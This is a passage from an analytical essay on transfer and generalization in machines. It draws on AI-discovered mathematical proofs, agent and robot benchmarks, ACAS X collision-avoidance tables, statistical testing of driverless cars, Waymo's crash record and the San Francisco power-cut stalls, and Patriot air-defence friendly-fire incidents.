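Nine mathematicians signed the paper and added their own comments. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought the proof showed that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. In its written reasoning, the model quickly tried ideas from many parts of mathematics, mostly looking for a counterexample. Once it found the crucial idea, it worked methodically towards the proof.

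Thomas Bloom was impressed too, but put more weight on knowledge and patience. To find the construction, a person would have needed to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, think it worthwhile to generalize his grid, and know enough of the relevant number theory. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of the original grid.

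The approach may look natural only in hindsight. Sawin explained that the obvious generalization is to choose one richer system and take larger and larger pieces of it. That only gives Erdős's bound again, with no sign that a different system would help, so a mathematician who tried it would have had good reason to stop. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample and failed. He had thought of raising the degree, but found it a frightening approach that takes a lot of time and often doesn't work.

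Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. His hints for this proof were to look for a counterexample, to generalize the best known construction, and to try systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. An expert might need more, but he guessed the full list would be fairly short. He thought Guth and Katz's solution of a related problem, about how few different distances n points can have, would need a much longer list.

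Most students in the tumour experiments needed a hint to use a story they had just read, but OpenAI's model found its approach without one. Understanding AI reports that the postdoctoral researcher Xiao Ma later got GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. This is the same gap between using an idea and thinking of it that the students showed, but on a much harder problem.

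The commenters disagree more about how much credit the model deserves than about whether it transferred anything. The model was patient enough to follow an unpromising path and knew the tools from wide reading, but it still had to connect those tools to a problem nobody had used them on. This refutes premise 2 if the premise means that machines never carry a method over to a new problem.

It is harder to judge how far the model carried the method from its earlier uses. Erdős's grid already relied on number theory, so applying number theory to geometry was a smaller step than it sounds. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, pointed out that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. Mathematicians would normally assume that a person who left out such work hadn't read it, but a language model is in some sense familiar with all of it. Wood believed that a group with the right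 expertise would have found a counterexample if asked to look for one, but nobody had a reason to ask.

### One idea that people could shorten

Krakauer and colleagues would ask whether the model found a compact idea that can do "more with less". One indirect test is whether people can extract such an idea from the proof and use it.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned the switch puzzle 3-SAT, passes this test fairly well. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Their proofs are simpler partly because they didn't aim for the fastest possible method. Bernardo Subercaseaux noticed that the result also gives an ordinary computer a slightly faster way to imitate one that can guess correctly.

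A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and explore approaches. Their short proof shows that the result can be proved without a vast collection of special cases, but because it is an alternative proof, it doesn't show that the model's argument contained the same short idea.

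Finding an answer did not always mean that people fully understood it. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and the paper's page is labeled "Human understanding: some parts".

The idea also has limited reach. According to Computational Complexity, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the faster method loses its advantage. The method doesn't help with 3-SAT in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. A machine can therefore find a deep general method that is useless for any task an agent will meet.

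### A proof too long to read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a certain function (the inputs where its value is zero) lie on one line, apart from a well-understood set. These zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. If the hypothesis is true, the primes stay about as close to their expected density as possible.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that two groups that maintain Lean and its library confirmed the proof within a day.

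*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps:

1. Prove that certain weighted sums over primes never rise above a limit within very long stretches of numbers.
2. Show that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums above that limit, so there is none.
3. Use a known symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left.

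Mathematicians understand the last two steps well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory.

The first step also contains a case of transfer. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's in an announcement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Stepanov proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method relies on multiplicity, meaning that a polynomial can be zero several times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, so the new proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, whose length Claude suggested. Theta lifts are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another.

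Alpöge says he was already combining two ideas in a simplified problem and guided the work to the right analogous setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The case is strong evidence that a person and a model can carry a method a long way together, but the unit distance proof is better evidence of what a model can do without help.

The proof's length is poor evidence about whether a short idea lies behind it. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. The new version is more than 200 times shorter, and six checking programs accepted it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted he had made the proof long because he found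 big numbers funny, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

Each shorter version shows that the argument can be at least that short, but nobody knows how short it can get. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of AI, and it still leaves thirteen statements unproved. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of much of the rest, but not of the hard estimate about primes. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

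De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should give people insight, and that these AI proofs don't. Their objection concerns what mathematicians gain from the proof. A machine could have used a compact idea that nobody has yet managed to explain, or it could have combined hundreds of separate techniques without any such idea. Checking that every line is correct doesn't show which it did.

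### Attempts and checkers

Successful proofs reach the public far more often than failed attempts. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's problems and announced the most impressive result. Wood warned that the unit distance result doesn't show all the times AI produced a false proof. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that Bloom's website lists about 1,000 Erdős problems, of which about 380 had solutions by September 2025. People and AI systems solved roughly 50 more in early 2026.

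When OpenAI ran the model repeatedly on the unit distance problem with the largest computing budget, it solved the problem about half the time, according to Understanding AI, so its original success was not a fluke. But those runs measure reliability on a problem that OpenAI already knew the model could solve. To estimate how often models carry methods over to new problems, researchers would need to choose a list of problems in advance and count every failure.

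The Riemann hypothesis comes closer to meeting that condition, because people had named it as a target decades earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued for this reason that nobody can dismiss it as a problem that happened to suit machines. Mowshowitz reports that shortly before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. Naming the target in advance makes selection a much weaker explanation, though it doesn't show how many other problems AI still can't solve.

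A proof checker such as Lean helps a model find proofs as well as verify them. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%, and Lean can identify a correct one. Without a checker, someone who chose one of the 500 at random would still have only a 1% chance of being right. Business and military plans have no equivalent of Lean, and there may be only one chance to try them.

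### Long work without a checker

People have to judge most work. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural drawings and games. Human evaluators compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judged the best agent's work acceptable on 2.5% of the projects. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the score is a poor guide to present systems, but the types of failure are still informative. Some agents delivered damaged files or left out part of the job. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next.

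None of these is clearly a failure of transfer. An agent that draws an inconsistent house may know that a house should look the same from both sides, but fail to keep track of the details or see its own drawing clearly. So a low score on unfamiliar work can make a machine look worse at transfer than it is.

Long tasks are also difficult because a small mistake can spoil everything that follows. Even if every step is routine, an agent that gets each one right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will complete 100 steps without error only about 37% of the time.

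In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. Ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee were each simple jobs. Most runs with the better models made money, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. In some of these, the model forgot orders or wrongly assumed that goods had arrived, and then it rarely recovered. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model running out of room for its earlier text, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them. They also weren't failures to adapt to something new, since the rules never changed.

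An agent can also keep lessons from one task for the next. *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) had a model extract routines from earlier work on websites and replace particular names with general terms. For example, after learning how to find a place by its name, the agent could reuse that routine as the first step in finding the place's postcode. The agent's success rate on a set of simulated websites rose from 23.5% to 35.5%. The model's parameters didn't change, so the improvement came from the written routines.

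Much of this is near transfer, since the agent reused routines on the same kinds of site. The reuse also depends on storing the right lessons. Without a checker, another model has to judge which runs succeeded, and if it accepts a failed run, the agent may repeat the mistake in every similar task. Choosing what to reuse was also a problem in the delivery-route experiments, where an old heuristic helped in only 5 of 16 comparisons, even though the experimenters could measure every route exactly.

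The best way to find the cause of a failure is to supply one missing thing and run the task again. When Singh and colleagues told agents what had changed on the computer, the agents recovered most of their lost performance, so much of the shortfall came from missing information. The rest more likely reflects poor transfer, because the agents had the fact they needed and still didn't adapt their method. OpenAI tested memory the same way on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the setup to let a model keep its reasoning between moves, and the same model scored much higher.

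### Robots in unfamiliar homes

A robot in an unfamiliar home has to cope with all these problems and also move things. In *π0.5* (2025), the American robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a model to control wheeled robots with two arms, then had them tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The robots could often put dishes in a sink or make a bed, but not reliably.

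The company varied the number of homes in the training data. Performance improved as it added more, and with about 100 homes the model did roughly as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. In this experiment, covering enough homes largely made up for never having seen the test homes. But the robot had no stored plan for a new kitchen and had to apply what it had learned about sinks and drawers elsewhere, so wide coverage worked by making transfer easier.

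Data from other sources helped too. Over 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than these mobile robots doing housework, such as other types of robot or labelled pictures from the web. Leaving out the other robots' data made performance worse, and leaving out the web data particularly hurt the robot's handling of unfamiliar kinds of object. This is more direct evidence of transfer than a good score in a new home, because the company controlled which data the model was trained on.

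The remaining failures had different causes. Some cabinets were physically hard for the robot to open, which no analogy with another cabinet would fix. Sometimes the robot's own arm hid the spill it was supposed to wipe up, so it lacked information that a second camera might have supplied. It could also open and close the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away, which suggests that it needed a better record of what it had already done. Of these failures, trouble with an unfamiliar drawer handle is the most likely to be poor transfer, provided that the gripper can hold the handle and the robot already opens similar drawers. An engineer could test this by steering the same arm by remote control. If the engineer can open the drawer using only the robot's cameras to see, the hardware and the view are good enough, and the fault lies in what the robot learned or how it applied it.

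## Prepared responses in use: aircraft collision avoidance and driverless cars

Engineers can come close to listing the ways two aircraft might meet in the air, though nobody can list every kitchen a household robot may have to tidy. One collision avoidance system mainly looks up answers that a computer calculated long before the flight. Driverless cars also use prepared responses, but there is no complete list of the situations they may meet on the road.

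### A table for two aircraft

Flight plans and air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. As a last resort, a collision avoidance system on board gives the pilots instructions, mostly in the final minute before a possible collision. Airliners have carried one such system, TCAS, since the 1990s. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain that TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both aircraft forward, chooses between climbing and descending, and advises the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough room. Awkward cases needed many more rules, and changing one could have effects that were hard to predict. TCAS's successor, ACAS X, uses a table instead of hand-written rules.

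For each situation, the table holds a penalty for every manoeuvre, and ACAS X advises the manoeuvre with the lowest penalty. The version for airliners describes a situation with five quantities: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are too close horizontally, and the previous advice. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the system can give 16 pieces of advice, plus "clear of conflict" when the pilot need not do anything.

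Engineers divide each quantity into steps, so the number of situations is finite, and calculate the expected penalties by dynamic programming, starting from a collision and working backwards in time. The calculation uses a model in which the other aircraft accelerates at random and the pilot takes an unpredictable time to respond. A collision carries a large penalty, and giving or changing advice carries a small one.

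In an invented example, a collision costs 1,000 points and telling the pilot to climb costs 10. In situation A, the aircraft are about to meet at the same altitude. Doing nothing leads to a collision 40% of the time and climbing leads to one 5% of the time, so the expected costs are

do nothing: 0.40 × 1,000 = 400

climb: 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60.

The lowest penalty the pilot can get in A is therefore 60. In situation B, a few seconds earlier, doing nothing has a 10% chance of leading to A, and otherwise the aircraft pass safely. Climbing in B removes all danger but carries a penalty of 10. Doing nothing carries an expected penalty of only 0.10 × 60 = 6, so the table's entry for B is to wait. Katz and colleagues describe the same pattern in ACAS X, where it can be better for two aircraft flying level at nearly the same altitude to wait until it is clear which will pass above the other.

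ACAS X still has to do some calculation during the flight, because its sensors are imperfect. If there is a 70% chance that the aircraft are in B and a 30% chance that they are in A, the system weights the stored costs by those probabilities. The expected cost is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 400 ≈ 124 for doing nothing and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25 for climbing. The system therefore tells the pilot to climb, even though B is more likely and the advice for B is to do nothing.

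The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise turning. For turns it uses seven quantities: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, both speeds, the time until the two are too close vertically, and the previous advice. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give the number of steps for each. There is one table for each of the five possible previous pieces of advice, and each table covers

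41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 × 10 ≈ 90 million situations.

A second intruder would add five more quantities and make each table about 7.5 million times larger. ACAS X avoids this by looking up each intruder separately. It scores each manoeuvre by the worse of the two results, then chooses the manoeuvre with the best score. If intruders are equally close on the left and the right, it may advise no turn. This is a simple kind of run-time reasoning, and it lets a table for pairs of aircraft deal with larger groups.

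### Fitting the table into a drone

The five tables take up several gigabytes, a lot for a drone's computer, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate an early prototype. The networks needed about a thousandth of the space (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

Boniol and colleagues compared five of these networks with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the advice was to do nothing, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was to turn. An overall average would hide this weakness. If 95% of situations required no action (an invented share), the network with the lowest agreement on turns would still match its table 96% of the time, despite giving different advice in 43% of the situations that required a turn.

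Different advice isn't always dangerous, since a gentle left turn may avoid a collision as well as a sharp one. The prototype also used nine steps for the time until the aircraft are too close vertically, while Boniol and colleagues' tables use ten, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the table.

Formal verification can show whether the networks are safe. It proves mathematically that a system has a given property in every case that fits stated assumptions. Most early work on these networks concerned single decisions, such as whether a network always commands a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But a network could pass that test and still steer a drone into a collision, because both aircraft keep moving and the advice may change a second later.

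Bak and Tran therefore checked whole encounters, working backwards as dynamic programming does:

1. Start with every near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart.
2. Calculate where they could have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those positions, and keep the ones where their advice would have led to the near-collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, or until the aircraft are more than ten nautical miles apart, where an encounter begins.

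To make the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, headings and speeds before giving them to the networks. If they could trace a near-collision back to the start of an encounter, they used finer rounding until they found a near-collision that the original networks would also cause.

Bak and Tran did find such cases, even assuming perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. When they restricted the drone's speed further, they could prove that the networks with rounded inputs were safe. That proof doesn't cover the original networks or another aircraft that turns. The counterexamples are failures of the compressed prototype, not of the table it imitated.

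Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables without changing any of the advice. They used a binary decision diagram, a network of yes/no questions in which routes that lead to the same answers merge. Neighbouring situations usually call for the same advice, so many routes merge. One table of 90 million situations needed only 483,638 questions. An engineer can check the diagram exhaustively, and they confirmed that every situation had exactly one piece of advice.

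Chapman said Ginsberg's count of universal plans ignored this structure. But the diagram keeps only the best manoeuvre and drops the costs of the others. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that ACAS X uses those costs when there are several intruders. ACAS X also needs them to weigh uncertain sensor readings, as in the example of A and B.

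### Why a table works in the air

Every case can be covered here mainly because a few numbers are enough to describe an encounter. One more quantity, divided into 40 steps, would make each table 40 times larger, so a system that needed five more would be impractical.

The physics is also well known. An airliner can't stop or reverse, and engineers can calculate where it might be in the next minute. The pilot has few options, so the computer can compare all of them in every situation. Aviation authorities also keep the task simple by requiring large aircraft to carry transponders that report their altitude and by having both aircraft's systems coordinate their advice.

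The task is still not completely closed, because physics doesn't determine what pilots do. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with the advice from TCAS. A larger table would not have helped. The remedy was to change pilots' procedures, which now give the collision avoidance system priority over controllers.

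Engineers also need evidence that their model of other aircraft is realistic. For the United States, they built a model from nine months of radar data and used it to simulate encounters. If the chance of a near-collision in an encounter is one in a billion, they would have to simulate billions of ordinary encounters to measure it. They can instead simulate dangerous encounters more often than they really occur, then adjust the estimated probability to account for this.

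The airliner version of ACAS X then went through 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and nine months of operational flights, which showed that it needed further adjustments. So even a table with an entry for every situation needed testing in the air. Simulations of the older TCAS suggest that it reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and their pilots follow its advice.

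### Catalogues for an open road

A driverless car may have to distinguish a plastic bag from a dog, or a man waving at the car from one waving at a friend. A short list of numbers can't describe all this. Developers reduce the problem by limiting the conditions in which the car operates, which the industry calls its operational design domain. According to Quartz (2026), for example, Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

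Within those conditions, engineers sort traffic into types of scenario, such as changing lanes, emergency braking, or another car cutting in, and simulate many versions of each with different speeds and distances. This makes an unlimited number of situations look like a finite catalogue. Regulators also want such catalogues. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) describes a proposed approval process in which the test scenarios must adequately cover the operating conditions.

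Replaying recorded traffic isn't enough to test driverless cars, as Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* One version of the software might move into a gap between two recorded cars and get too close to them. A more cautious version may not change lanes, so the same recording no longer tests a lane change. Engineers need to generate new tests for each version.

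The international standard ISO 21448 addresses scenarios missing from the catalogue. It divides scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains. Developers can fix the hazardous scenarios they know about, but they must also argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) says this requires statistical testing.

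There may be too many unknown scenarios to find. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns of a "heavy tail", a huge number of different events that are each very rare but together pose a substantial risk. In that case, engineers could fix every problem they found without greatly reducing the chance of meeting another. Finding enough of these events before release might cost more than any developer could afford.

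### How many miles are enough?

Developers could avoid catalogues altogether by driving the cars and counting the deaths. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which calculated how far the cars would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the rate per mile was F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If a driverless car had the same rate, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be

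(1 − F)ⁿ.

To show with 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as people, a developer needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 ÷ F ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required distance, assuming that nobody dies. By the same reasoning, a single death would raise that distance to about 435 million miles.

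Stronger claims need far more driving. A fleet with a death rate close to the human one would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. If its death rate were 20% lower than the human one, it would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference. The same comparison for reported injuries takes only 161 million miles, because injuries are more common.

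Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a car's safety by test driving alone before they release it. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists later methods that may help by combining mileage with prior knowledge about the car.

Unlike a catalogue, counting deaths measures performance without anyone having to list the situations. But it works only if the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later. It also requires the car to stay the same, but developers keep updating its software. Kalra and Paddock noted that verifying an improvement statistically would take many millions more miles.

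### Estimating what is missing

An engineer with a log of past drives can estimate how much the log leaves out. The method is named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1953, and Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the Good-Turing estimate as the fraction of cases in a sample whose type appears exactly once:

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ number of types seen once ÷ number of cases.

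This works because a case whose type appears only once in the log would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. Checking each case this way shows how often a case would have been new.

For example, suppose that a fleet logs a million junction crossings and finds 2,000 types that occurred only once. The chance that the next crossing is of an unseen type is about

2,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.2%.

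If the fleet crosses another million junctions the next day, about 2,000 of those crossings, or 0.2%, will be of types missing from the log. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives a limit on the typical error of this estimate. With a million logged cases, the error is at most about 0.08 percentage points, so 0.2% is a usable figure. With only 10,000, it could be as large as 0.8 points.

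The estimate doesn't give the chance of an accident, because a car may handle an unfamiliar junction well by using a general rule. If its rules worked for 99% of the 2,000 unseen crossings, they would fail at only 20. One earlier example may also not be enough for a car to respond reliably, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to count situations with too few examples as well as those with none.

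Hauer and colleagues asked how much data is enough to call a catalogue of scenario types complete. They used the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many stickers someone must buy at random to complete an album. They added an imaginary, undiscovered type to the catalogue and simulated how many samples it would take to see every type at least once. If an engineer has collected more samples than that and found nothing new, an undiscovered type as common as the imaginary one probably doesn't exist.

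*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to drone recordings of German motorways. The table shows how many samples would give a 95% chance of seeing every type, for three frequencies of the undiscovered type.

| Catalogue | Known types | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
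| City, based on US data (Hauer and colleagues) | 6 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| City, invented (Hauer and colleagues) | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Motorway (Roßberg and colleagues) | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Motorway, finer types (Roßberg and colleagues) | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

When the undiscovered type is much rarer than all the others, the answer is about three divided by its probability. This is Kalra and Paddock's formula again, applied to a new type of scenario instead of a death.

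Hauer and colleagues concluded that the number of known types hardly matters, but Roßberg and colleagues reported that their results contradicted this. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because splitting traffic into finer types creates some very rare ones. Rare types take longer to collect, which is also why the invented city catalogue needed more data.

How engineers define a type can therefore determine whether their catalogue passes. Roßberg and colleagues trained their system on 9,841 recorded scenarios. If an undiscovered type would occur once in 1,000 scenarios, that is enough for 64 types but not for 253. The Good-Turing estimate has the same weakness. It is 100% if every small difference makes a new type, because each crossing is then unique, and zero if "crossing a junction" is a single type. Coarse types make a catalogue look complete by grouping situations that may need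 different responses.

Even a catalogue that passes may leave out types slightly rarer than the chosen frequency, and a large fleet could still meet those every day. Both methods also assume that the samples are independent and come from the same conditions the car will meet. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Roßberg and colleagues balanced their data to make staying in lane, changing left and changing right about equally common, so the frequencies in it don't match those of a real motorway.

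### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of an average human driver over the same distance.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
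| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. The count includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

The human figures come from police records of crashes involving ordinary passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusted them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. It made no such allowance for serious crashes or crashes in which an airbag deployed, so any bias in those comparisons probably favours the human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator and that other researchers can check.

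The distance is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle how the cars compare with human drivers on deaths. Their figure requires that no one die over that distance and uses a national rate that includes motorways and rural roads, while Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. The evidence on injuries is strong, but it came after the cars were already carrying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and says it uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready.

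This record counts against the claim that machines can't cope with complex open tasks. Driving on mapped city streets is a restricted version of driving, but nobody can list everything that happens there. The record is much weaker evidence about transfer, because a low crash rate can have other causes. Kalra and Paddock point out that a driverless car is never drunk, and that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. A car could crash less often than the average driver because it is never drunk or distracted in ordinary traffic, even if it handled strange situations worse than people do.

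Crash figures also leave out some failures. A car that stops in the middle of a junction and stays there may hurt nobody, so it doesn't appear in the table.

### The night the signals went out

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic signals across the city. Waymo had prepared its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and by its account they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But many of the cars stopped and waited, adding to the traffic jams.

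The cause was a second prepared response. A car at a dark signal would sometimes request confirmation before going ahead, and a human gave it, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and the answers came late. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that such vehicles generally stop when they are unsure.

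Some invented figures show why smaller power cuts gave no warning. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive two. If a small power cut raises this to 15, every car still gets an answer quickly. If a larger one raises it to 25, the backlog grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next to ask will wait 15 minutes. Traffic stops even though the staff are working as fast as before and each car is following its instructions.

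Waymo had foreseen that a car might meet a dead traffic signal and be unsure what to do. But it had not prepared well enough for hundreds of dead signals at the same time, with cars across the city relying on the same staff. Repeated tests with one car at one dead signal would not have revealed the problem, because the failure depended on what the other cars were doing.

Combinations like this are hard to cover because their number grows as fast as in Ginsberg's count, so 20 separate problems can combine in more than a million ways. Most combinations are harmless. A dead signal and a flat tyre, for example, don't make each other much worse. Combinations are dangerous when the problems share a cause or the responses need the same resource, and engineers can look for these without testing every combination.

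Statistical estimates about unseen cases are also less reliable when cases share a cause. One power cut caused all 7,000 dark signals, so they weren't independent samples. Someone reading a log of ordinary days would find a few scattered dead signals and could conclude that they were rare and harmless.

The default response, stopping, had the same weakness. It is often sensible when one car can't handle a situation, since other drivers can go round it, but when many cars stop at busy junctions, they block the road for everyone, including ambulances. Waymo eventually paused its service, had its cars pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves.

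This account comes from Waymo, which did not say how many cars stopped or for how long. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, published a commentary arguing that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about this and other incidents. Human drivers were also stuck. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and the city advised people to stay at home.

The remote staff make it harder to say what the cars could do by themselves. When a person responds to a car's request for guidance on whether to proceed, that person supplies some of the run-time reasoning and can use knowledge the car lacks. This lets a company run cars on an open task without preparing for every case, as long as few cars need help at once. But unusual events tend to affect many cars together, so staff shortages are most likely during those events, when the cars most need help.

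After the power cut, Waymo began updating all its cars with information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. An unlit traffic signal looks the same whether one junction or a whole district has lost power, but waiting for confirmation makes much less sense when the whole district has. A human driver might have inferred the wider power cut from the unlit shop windows.

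An update can reach the whole fleet, whereas each human driver has to learn the lesson separately. But Waymo's engineers had to see the failure before they could correct it, and the new software may have weaknesses that will appear only in the next large event. A human driver who had just crossed nine dark junctions would be unlikely to ask for permission at the tenth. If the cars had also been able to apply an answer from one junction at the next, staff would have had far fewer requests to handle that night.

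## Judging autonomous weapons

A Waymo car unsure at a dark junction could stop and wait for a person to answer, but an air defence crew can't wait long, because the object on its radar may be a missile aimed at them. Armed forces automated much of air defence decades ago, and some of the best-documented failures of military automation come from it.

### Two friendly aircraft

Patriot is an American system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it destroyed two friendly aircraft within two weeks.

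On 23 March a Patriot battery hit a British Tornado as it came in to land in Kuwait, killing both crew. The British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry in 2004. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, because of its flight path and because it didn't answer an electronic "friend or foe" signal, probably owing to a fault on board. The flight-path criteria were broad enough to fit such missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The battery's crew had a poor picture of the airspace because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had practised recognizing threats but not false alarms, and they had about a minute to decide. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

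On 2 April Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire by itself. Then a radar showed an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

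The Tornado's situation was foreseen but mishandled. Engineers fit friend-or-foe equipment because they know that air defences can mistake friends for enemies. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that this equipment had repeatedly performed badly in exercises. The Hornet's situation was closer to unforeseen. Interference, standby and automatic mode were all familiar, but nobody seems to have worked out how they would interact. As in San Francisco, a precaution that made sense by itself contributed to the failure.

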